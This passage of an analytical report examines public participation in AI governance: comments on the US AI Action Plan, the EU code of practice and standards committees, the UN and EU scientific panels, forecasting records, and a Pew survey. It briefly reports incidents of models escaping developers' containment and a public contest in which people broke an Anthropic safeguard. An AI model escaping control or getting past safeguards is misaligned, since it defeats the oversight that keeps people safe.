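Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the submissions closely for *The People Have Spoken* and found that the industry was also divided. OpenAI and Google wanted federal policy to override state AI laws. Meta opposed export controls on open models, which anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted strict export controls. Anthropic also argued that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Outside the industry, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally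 enforceable checks for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before government bodies adopted AI tools.

Carvão and colleagues also used a Google model to sort all the comments, and put 9,318 of them under "civil society". That category was broader than its name suggests, because it included individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase.

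The White House released the plan on July 23. *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the comments from 755 organisations. The table combines the analysis's findings with the requests that IFP and Carvão and colleagues described.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Protect creative work from AI training | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Did not mention copyright |
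| Build data centers and expand the power grid | Industry groups, frontier developers and others | Agreed, and promised faster permits |
| Teach people about AI and retrain workers | Universities, Amazon, Google and others | Agreed |
| Pass a national privacy law | Many organisations | Left it out |
| Set safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Set none |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google and venture capital firms | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
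| Tighten export controls | Anthropic and several think tanks | Agreed, and went further than most comments |

The number of people who asked for something didn't decide the outcome. Roughly 8,800 individuals wrote about copyright, but the plan contained nothing about it. When President Trump announced the plan, he said enforcing copyright should not go so far that it inhibited innovation. Officials could reasonably refuse to treat the comments as a vote, since artists who felt threatened had more reason to write than people who were content. But one paragraph explaining the omission would have answered most of the people who wrote in.

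The matches also don't show that companies got what they wanted because they asked, since the administration already favoured data centers and light regulation. IAPP treats the pressure on states as mainly the administration's own idea, even though several companies had asked the administration to override state laws. Another analyst could have counted this as a granted request, and IAPP doesn't explain how it coded the comments. A better test would compare the final plan with a draft officials wrote before reading the comments.

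The plan itself had no legal force, although the president signed three related executive orders that bind federal agencies.

Other consultations on AI have attracted far fewer people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared an earlier American request for comments on open models with consultations in Australia and Colombia. The United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73. Individuals wrote 74 percent of the American comments but only one of the Colombian ones. None of the governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. Australia did more than the others to talk to people directly, holding several roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants.

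### A thousand people and one EU code

The European Union went further and let outsiders help draft rules. The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers only loosely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators had added the subject late and that formal standards would have taken too long. Legislators therefore called for a code of practice. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while one that refuses must show compliance another way.

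In the summer of 2024 the EU's AI Office invited companies, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and independent experts to take part in drawing up the code. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote the code. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025.

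Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". Giving providers more access has a practical justification, since they have to carry out the code's measures and know which ones would fail. But a provider could also use a private workshop to argue that a measure was impossible, without other participants there to contradict it.

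In January 2025, with two versions of the code still to come, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the providers would do most of the work. It was therefore describing how the process was set up more than how it turned out.

### What happened to discrimination

One of the main disputes was over discrimination. An AI model that many employers use to screen job applicants could put the same group at a disadvantage thousands of times. The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models would have to address. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The compulsory list covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

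Civil society groups objected that this made fundamental rights optional. Birhane and colleagues repeat the charge and write that the code was diluted at each stage. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, whom *Regulating AI Agents* cites, blamed American companies in an article published shortly before the final version of the code.

There was a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but a fairly simple program can also discriminate against job applicants. The risk of discrimination also depends largely on how an employer uses the model, which its developer may not know. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, defended the first draft on related grounds, saying that developers would have to reduce risks "they are uniquely placed to address". Critics could reply that the same definition mentions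 harm to fundamental rights, and that a model's developer is often the only one who can examine its training data.

The final code partly reversed the change. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, when they look for systemic risks beyond the four on the compulsory list. But each developer decides whether such a risk is serious enough to count as systemic. The critics were right that the protection became weaker between the first and third drafts, and in the final code it is still weaker than in the first draft. The drafts alone can't show whether companies' objections, the legal argument or both persuaded the chairs.

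Providers had another advantage besides their workshops, because the code is voluntary and needed their signatures to be of much use. Any large provider could threaten not to sign. A civil society group could embarrass the Commission by walking out, but the code would still work without that group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU relies on technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that missed their deadlines, gave the drafting to a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and people and companies usually join by paying their national body a fee. In principle, a trade unionist can join as easily as an engineer from Microsoft.

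The committee doesn't publish a list of its members' employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people publicly linked to the committee.

| Members identified | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

This is the source of the often-repeated figure that 55 percent of the members are from companies or consultancies. The real share could be quite different, because the committee is larger than the sample. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put the committee at more than 300 experts. With 300 members, the share could be from 26 percent, if none of the missing members worked for companies or consultancies, to 78 percent, if all of them did. Consultants may also be easier to find than civil servants,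 since they have more reason to advertise their work on LinkedIn.

In February 2026 the European Commission cited a survey with the opposite result. The task group on inclusiveness had sent a questionnaire to the committee's experts in March 2025, and the Commission said the answers showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't say how many had answered, and outsiders can't access the results. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

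Both figures could be roughly right if consultants described themselves as independent. Without the consultants, companies made up only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. The dispute is therefore partly about whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose publicly.

### Joining a committee and staying on it

The membership figures also don't show how much each person does. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A member from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to documents, while some company experts had been working on standards for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that taking part in the meetings and gathering her members'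 views was a full-time job.

Anyone can join a process like this, but only people with time, money and experience can keep participating. The EU's code raised the same problem in a milder form. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the deadline for the second fell in mid-January, after the Christmas holidays. A company could give the job to a policy team, while a small charity might have had to choose between reading the draft and doing its ordinary work.

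A large company can also join several national bodies through its offices in different countries. One expert had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and say very similar things, and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegations vote on the standards and are supposed to follow positions agreed by their national committees. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 people on the British committee came from civil society.

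But companies don't always win. Large American firms pushed for the committee to adopt an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. European experts objected that the standard dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable, partly because it treated risk as a danger to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety or rights. The committee had to go through the text line by line and write its own version.

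According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute held up work on the quality management standard for more than a year. The standard appeared in October 2026. The companies lost the argument, but the delay may still have helped those that wanted more time before the rules applied.

People outside the committee can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, after the experts have settled its structure and most of its wording. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a country that belongs to CEN or CENELEC may respond, even without joining a national body. Kris Shrishak, who took part in the work for an Irish civil liberties group, said that drafting often began with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already had an internal policy could shape the draft from the start.

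Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that publishing their working papers would harm their commercial interests. In her decision of November 25, 2026, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. But she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, a request her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

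### Paying people to take part

The EU already pays some outsiders to work on standards. It recognises four organisations, which represent small businesses (about 1.65 million euros in an average year), consumers (1.37 million), the environment (833,000) and workers (366,000). They can speak in the committees but not vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for standards on risk and quality management, and the workers' organisation, ETUC, leads the task group on inclusiveness, so the money seems to have helped them do more than observe.

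But the grants cover standards of every kind, and the recipients decide how much to spend on AI. The environmental group gets more than twice as much as ETUC but seems only to monitor the AI work, according to the Commission. Funding named people to attend the AI meetings for two or three years would address the problem more directly. Paying 20 independent experts 100,000 euros each would cost 2 million euros a year, much less than the digital industry spends on lobbying the EU.

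Whoever chose the 20 experts would gain influence over the standards. The Commission might prefer experts who were easy to work with, and experts who wanted another contract might avoid annoying it. Longer, non-renewable contracts would reduce this pressure, as would leaving the choice to a body that has no part in reviewing the standards.

### Giving reasons

Publishing reasons for rejecting comments costs less than paying participants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group advising the state, shows how this can work. The group put a draft online in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final report summarised the criticisms and explained how the group had used them.

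An agency that receives 10,000 comments can't reply to each person, but it seldom needs to, because many comments make the same point. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise and to record how the agency dealt with each substantive objection. Form letters would count as a sign of how much people cared, but not as separate technical evidence. Fabricated comments would make even that sign unreliable. Someone would also have to check that the software hadn't put an unusual but important objection in a large group of routine ones.

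If, as Love's findings suggest, agencies already cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court, requiring them to give more reasons could make their legal writing more careful without changing their decisions. Reasons are more useful when they are specific enough to check. If an agency writes that a test would cost small firms too much, rather than just "We considered this concern," a commenter can look up the price and challenge the claim.

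### Who is in the room

Equal meeting rights would have made the most difference to the EU's code, where the rules of the process kept other participants out of the providers' workshops. A lab may have good reason to describe a security weakness in private, but it has much less reason to argue in private that a rule on discrimination is too strict. The chairs could have limited closed sessions to confidential information, let a few civil society experts attend those sessions under the same duty of confidentiality, and published a list of the changes that providers asked for.

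Most members of the standards committee can already speak, so an equal right to attend adds little. It would help more to know who employs each speaker, and to count colleagues from the same company as one voice when judging whether the experts agree. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules bar members with conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that build AI. But a rule could require experts to declare a conflict without making them leave.

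## Choosing advisers by open application and by tested skill

Anyone with enough time and money can join a standards committee, so its membership depends heavily on who turns up. Open calls and tests of skill give the organiser more control over who is selected. The United Nations filled its scientific panel on AI by open application, and researchers have used forecasting tournaments to find out who is good at predicting AI's progress.

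### An open call for forty experts

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required the Secretary-General to run an open call and recommend 40 people for three-year terms. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

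The resolution also required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". A July draft from the United Nations (2025) had no such clause. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final wording looks like a compromise, since governments could nominate experts but could not insist on their appointment.

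The United Nations accepted applications for about five weeks, until October 31, 2025. According to its *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants for the unpaid post had to submit a form and a CV of at most three pages, in English. Its *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. About 1.5 percent of them got a place.

Secretary-General António Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The digital office now also coordinates the panel's secretariat, although Oweke says member states had been unwilling to let it do that job alone.

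Guterres announced his 40 nominees for the AI panel on February 4, 2026, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Eight days later, the General Assembly made two unrelated appointments without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

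The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government was also concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members, according to the Associated Press. The complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN named the criteria and the reviewers, but its public account omits how the reviewers scored people and how many of the 40 members had a government's backing. A fuller account probably wouldn't have changed the American vote, though, because the United States objected to any UN involvement in AI governance.

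Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, who works for Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39.

### Who got in

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and most of them are academics. Four work mainly for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists no one as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic. Several others have founded smaller technology companies, and some hold positions close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

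The cap on nationality spreads the seats less widely than it seems to. Only two members are American, but nine more have posts at American universities or companies, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Latvian at Princeton. Of the eight members from African countries, four hold professorships in Europe or North America. Credentials can reproduce an existing advantage even in a fair contest, because reviewers looking for outstanding expertise will often find it in people whom a rich university has already selected, trained and paid. The selection still brought in people whom an American or European government probably would not have appointed, such as the head of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at Makerere University in Uganda.

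Members also need another source of income. In its first three months the panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. If each virtual meeting took two hours, someone who attended them all would have spent more than 120 hours, or three working weeks, not counting reading and drafting. A professor can count this as part of the job, and a company may consider it worth an employee's time. A freelance researcher or the only lawyer at a small charity would have to give up paid work. The resolution encourages donors to cover travel for people from developing countries, but travel funding does not replace lost wages.

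### Declarations that nobody outside can read

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, so the rule became stricter during the negotiations. The final resolution requires the UN to make voluntary contributions public but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

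In September 2026 a British news outlet questioned the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. A tie to a donor can be anything from a salary to a grant that a colleague received years ago, and it does not by itself show that anyone changed a finding. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge how serious each tie was.

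Even good declarations of interest can miss a problem when the same person advises several bodies. Yoshua Bengio, whom the members elected as co-chair alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, also chaired a report for the British government and helped to write the EU's code of practice. Kahl (2026) points out in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British funding program that pays for a project he leads. The British government also awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the institute he founded, partly because he chaired the report. Kahl objects that each role can be properly managed while nobody checks how the roles fit together. An open call doesn't solve this, because the most distinguished applicants are likely to hold the most seats already.

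### A report in three months

The panel published its first report on July 1, 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. The panel is allowed to inform policy but not to recommend particular policies. Its next annual report is due in May 2027.

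A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made four main complaints:

- The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations by individual members.
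- It presents a broad consensus, although the panel is supposed to document disagreement as well.
- It warns that developers assess their own systems, then relies on evidence from developers for many of its claims about what AI can do.
- It gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members.

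The complaint about disagreement seems the strongest. Readers of the report learn that no member is expected to endorse every point, but not which points divided the panel. The complaint about emphasis is less clear, because the report also covers deepfake abuse, mental health, jobs and children's rights. Without an account of how the panel decided how much space to give each subject, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence or the membership drove that decision. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, raises a related problem, arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the responsibility of the people who build it.

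Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The UN says that it does not review or approve the findings, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. This freedom let the panel work quickly, whereas full climate assessments take six or seven years, largely because so many people review them. But the resolution left the panel to write its own rules for settling disagreements and handling conflicts of interest. In February, Britain asked the members to agree on these rules and publish them.

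The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The EU's stricter version

The EU's AI Act also created a scientific panel, with the narrower job of advising the AI Office on general-purpose models and warning it about dangerous ones. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for people with a PhD or equivalent experience who were independent of any AI provider. The call ran for three months, and the Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026.

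| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 for three years | 60 for two years, renewable |
| Who appoints them | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Nationality | At most two from one country | One to three from each EU or associated country; at least 80% from these countries |
| Employees of AI developers | Allowed | Excluded |
| Declarations of interest | Required, with no duty to publish | Published |
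| Pay | None | Only for particular tasks |
| Powers | Reports and briefs | Can alert the AI Office to a risk and ask it to demand information from a developer |

The four UN members from American technology companies could not have joined the EU panel. Excluding them avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the panel loses their inside knowledge of how a lab works. The exclusion seems right for a body that helps enforce the law against those labs. A panel that only summarises research has a better case for including a few company scientists, provided readers can see who they are.

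The EU experts' powers depend on the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which lets the Commission investigate a model, and a third of the members can request information from a developer. The AI Office can refuse these requests. It also decides which tasks to commission, and experts earn money only for those tasks, under a rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Remuneration* (2025). It can dismiss experts who break the rules on independence and disclosure, according to another article on Springlex (2025).

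The panel held a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and then contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these covered every case in which a model had escaped containment and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel has therefore had a small but definite influence on what two labs have to explain to a regulator, which is more than most advisory bodies can show after six months.

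The EU's selection also favoured people who already belonged to a network. Five of the 60 experts, including the chair, are current or former members of a single research centre at the University of Cambridge. The centre has studied AI risk for years, so they may well have been among the best applicants. But they are likely to share more assumptions than five unconnected experts would, and a cap on nationality doesn't limit how many experts come from one institution.

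### What an open call leaves to the organiser

Published criteria can rule out some applicants, but they rarely determine which of the rest are chosen. Suppose 400 of the UN's 2,600 applicants had outstanding expertise. The Secretary-General could have drawn up many different lists of 40 from them, all balanced by region and gender. Two lists could both have met the criteria even if one was full of people who worry about losing control of AI and the other was full of people who think such worries distract from discrimination and job losses.

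Reviewers also disagree more than their final lists show. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on a quarter of them, and more than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. NeurIPS accepted more than a fifth of its submissions that year, whereas the UN panel accepted 1.5 percent of its applicants. A second set of equally careful reviewers would probably have chosen a largely different panel.

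The organiser of an advisory panel could choose members by lottery from the applicants who pass a quality threshold. The British Academy has awarded small research grants this way since 2022. Drawing lots within each region and publishing the threshold would stop anyone from picking members for their opinions, though the organiser would still decide what counts as quality. A simpler improvement would be to publish the scoring guide, the number of applicants who reached each stage and the names of members whom governments nominated.

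Companies may also gain influence through bodies other than the one that holds an open call. In July 2026, while the panel was presenting its report, the ITU was convening a separate commission on AI. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chaired it, and its members included the chief executive of Amazon, according to Common Dreams.

### How to score a forecast

A CV shows what someone has done and who was impressed by it. A forecasting record shows how often they were right, which is harder to fake. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average over all questions is the score:

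Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (f − o)²

where N is the number of questions, f is each forecast and o is each outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose Amina and Ben forecast whether a parliament will pass an AI bill this year and whether a lab will release a certain model by June. The bill passes, but the lab doesn't release the model.

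| | Amina's forecast | Amina's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes (it did) | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The lab releases the model (it didn't) | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.065 | | 0.085 |

Amina does slightly better overall. She also has no reason to exaggerate. If she thinks the bill has an 80 percent chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on that question. If she says 100 percent to sound confident, she can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

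Two questions are far too few to show that Amina is the better forecaster. If a series of unrelated events each have a 70 percent chance of happening, someone who always says 70 percent is a better forecaster than someone who always says 50. Yet after ten questions, the better forecaster is ahead only about 65 percent of the time, and the two are tied about 20 percent of the time. After 100 questions, the better forecaster is ahead about 98 percent of the time. An agency that wanted to hire by forecasting skill would therefore need candidates with long forecasting records, which most people who work on AI policy don't have.

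The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers collected forecasting records from thousands of volunteers in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency paid for between 2011 and 2015. They called the top 2 percent superforecasters. One was Bill Flack, a retired Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska, who would have had little chance of joining an expert panel on foreign affairs.

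### Experts and superforecasters on AI

In 2022 Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then spent months arguing in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Arguing hardly narrowed the gap.

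Brier scores can't settle that disagreement, because they can be calculated only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecast of 3 percent will score 0.0009 and one of 0.38 percent will score about 0.00001, both nearly perfect. The institute therefore also asked about nearer events, and in 2025 it checked the forecasts whose dates had passed.

Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The institute looked at three benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and at whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

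| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual result on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, where a lower score is better, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent scores 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3 percent scores 0.95. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and guessed 50 percent would have scored 0.25, much better than either.

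These results are a reason not to replace subject experts with general forecasters, but they are not strong evidence that the experts are right about extinction. All four questions were about how fast AI would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

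The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Readers who distrust the movement could suspect that this raised the experts' estimates of the risk, though those who trust it could reply that people worried about AI are the ones who study it.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, aims to build longer records by surveying its participants regularly for three years. It started in 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer questions. In the first results, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The public generally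 expected slower progress than the experts.

Asking questions repeatedly, rather than in a single tournament, lets researchers see who changes their mind when the evidence changes and score people soon enough for the scores to be useful. But the institute invited its experts because of their positions and reputations, so the exercise tests people who already have influence more than it helps outsiders gain it.

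### What a good forecaster is qualified to decide

A good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's next forecast on a similar question, but a weaker reason to trust them on a different kind of question, as the superforecasters' results on AI show. It is also weak evidence of whether they can draft a workable rule, notice an option nobody has mentioned or explain a decision to the people it affects.

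Policy questions are mostly about what would happen if a government acted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted attack if a licensing law passes and 9 percent if it doesn't. Parliament will either pass the law or not, so nobody can score both forecasts. Even if both are right, someone still has to make a value judgment about whether a three-point reduction is worth the burden on small companies and researchers. Estlund's question "what makes you boss?" applies to a forecaster with an excellent Brier score as much as to a professor.

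Giving good forecasters power could also make their forecasts a less reliable test of skill. An official who had predicted that no lab would pay a fine this year could make the forecast come true by not fining anyone. Forecasters are therefore probably more useful as advisers whose predictions are on record than as decision-makers.

The people who write the questions also have influence. A tournament about extinction and benchmark scores rewards those who follow frontier models closely. One about wrongful benefit cuts or biased hiring software would produce different winners, and might change who counts as an AI expert. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, also supports many AI policy fellowships. Organisers could reduce the question writers' influence by letting critics, unions and governments from poorer countries submit some of the questions.

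### Work tests, blind review and contests

Most jobs in AI governance depend on writing and judgement rather than forecasting. An employer can test writing and judgement directly with a work test, such as giving applicants two hours to summarise a bill or find the weak point in a safety report. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of research on hiring in ordinary jobs. On a scale where 0 means no relationship with later performance and 1 means a perfect one, work tests scored 0.33, interviews in which everyone was asked the same questions scored 0.42, and years of experience scored only 0.07. An organiser choosing on merit would therefore do better with a good test and a standard interview than by counting years on a CV, but would still misjudge many applicants.

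Hiding applicants' names can also help. At an AI-related computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues let some reviewers see who had written each paper and hid the names from others. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors and by about two for papers from top companies. A reviewer choosing advisers on AI could easily favour applicants from well-known labs in the same way.

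But anonymity doesn't always help outsiders. When Luc Behaghel and colleagues tested anonymous CVs in France, participating firms became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant backgrounds or poor neighbourhoods. The firms had volunteered for the trial, and may previously have made allowances for disadvantages that the anonymous CVs hid. Anonymity would also hide an applicant's employer, and with it possible conflicts of interest. An organiser could score the written work first and check interests afterwards.

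Contests rely least on credentials. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard by getting a model to answer eight forbidden questions. More than 300 people took part in over 300,000 chats. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every question, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in all. The company learned something its own staff had not found out. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani found a similar benefit when they studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outsiders. People whose fields were more distant from the problem were more likely to submit a winning solution.

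A contest gives its winner money and perhaps a reputation, but seldom any influence over later decisions. The people who broke Anthropic's safeguard did not get to decide whether the company should release the model that the safeguard protected. Anthropic also chose the eight questions, so nobody could win by showing that the company was worried about the wrong danger.

### Fellowships and free courses

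A program's acceptance rate depends partly on how much it advertises, so a low rate is not a reliable sign of quality, though it is often taken as one. A fellowship that takes 30 people out of 1,000 accepts 3 percent. If more advertising attracts another 2,000 applicants with no chance of a place, the rate falls to 1 percent, but the fellows are no better. The rate would mean more if programs also published how many applicants met the basic requirements.

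Programs prefer to report where their participants end up. Horizon, for example, found that its former fellows had stayed in policy or public service. MATS, which mainly trains technical AI safety researchers, surveyed people from its first four programs in 2024, and 78 percent of the 72 who replied were working on AI alignment or related research. Only 46 percent of the former participants replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others did such work, to about 90 percent, if all of them did.

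Even a complete survey would not show what the program had achieved, because people who win a place are usually keen on the field already. A better test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. Thijs Bol and colleagues made this comparison among young Dutch scientists applying for grants. Those just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, although reviewers had rated them almost the same. This was partly because those who missed out applied for fewer grants afterwards. If AI fellowships work similarly, a tiny difference in one reviewer's score could decide who is advising a senator ten years later.

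Free online courses avoid this by admitting far more people. BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit, teaches AI governance to people who work full-time in other fields. But even free courses can favour the better-off. John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 from Harvard and MIT and found that American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than average. Completing a course also doesn't give someone a position, so graduates still have to persuade an employer to hire them. Paying applicants for work tests and advisers for their time would do more to help people who can't afford to work for free. Paying each of the UN panel's 40 members 500 dollars a day for 30 days a year would cost 600,000 dollars annually.

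## Experiments with public deliberation on AI

Unlike open calls and tests of skill, which pick out unusual people, a lottery picks ordinary people, who tend to see AI differently from those who build and study it.

### Where the public and the experts differ

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

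| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| The government is more likely to regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The two groups disagreed sharply about whether AI would do good, but hardly at all about regulation. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. Many of the experts make a living from AI, so their optimism could come from knowledge, self-interest or both.

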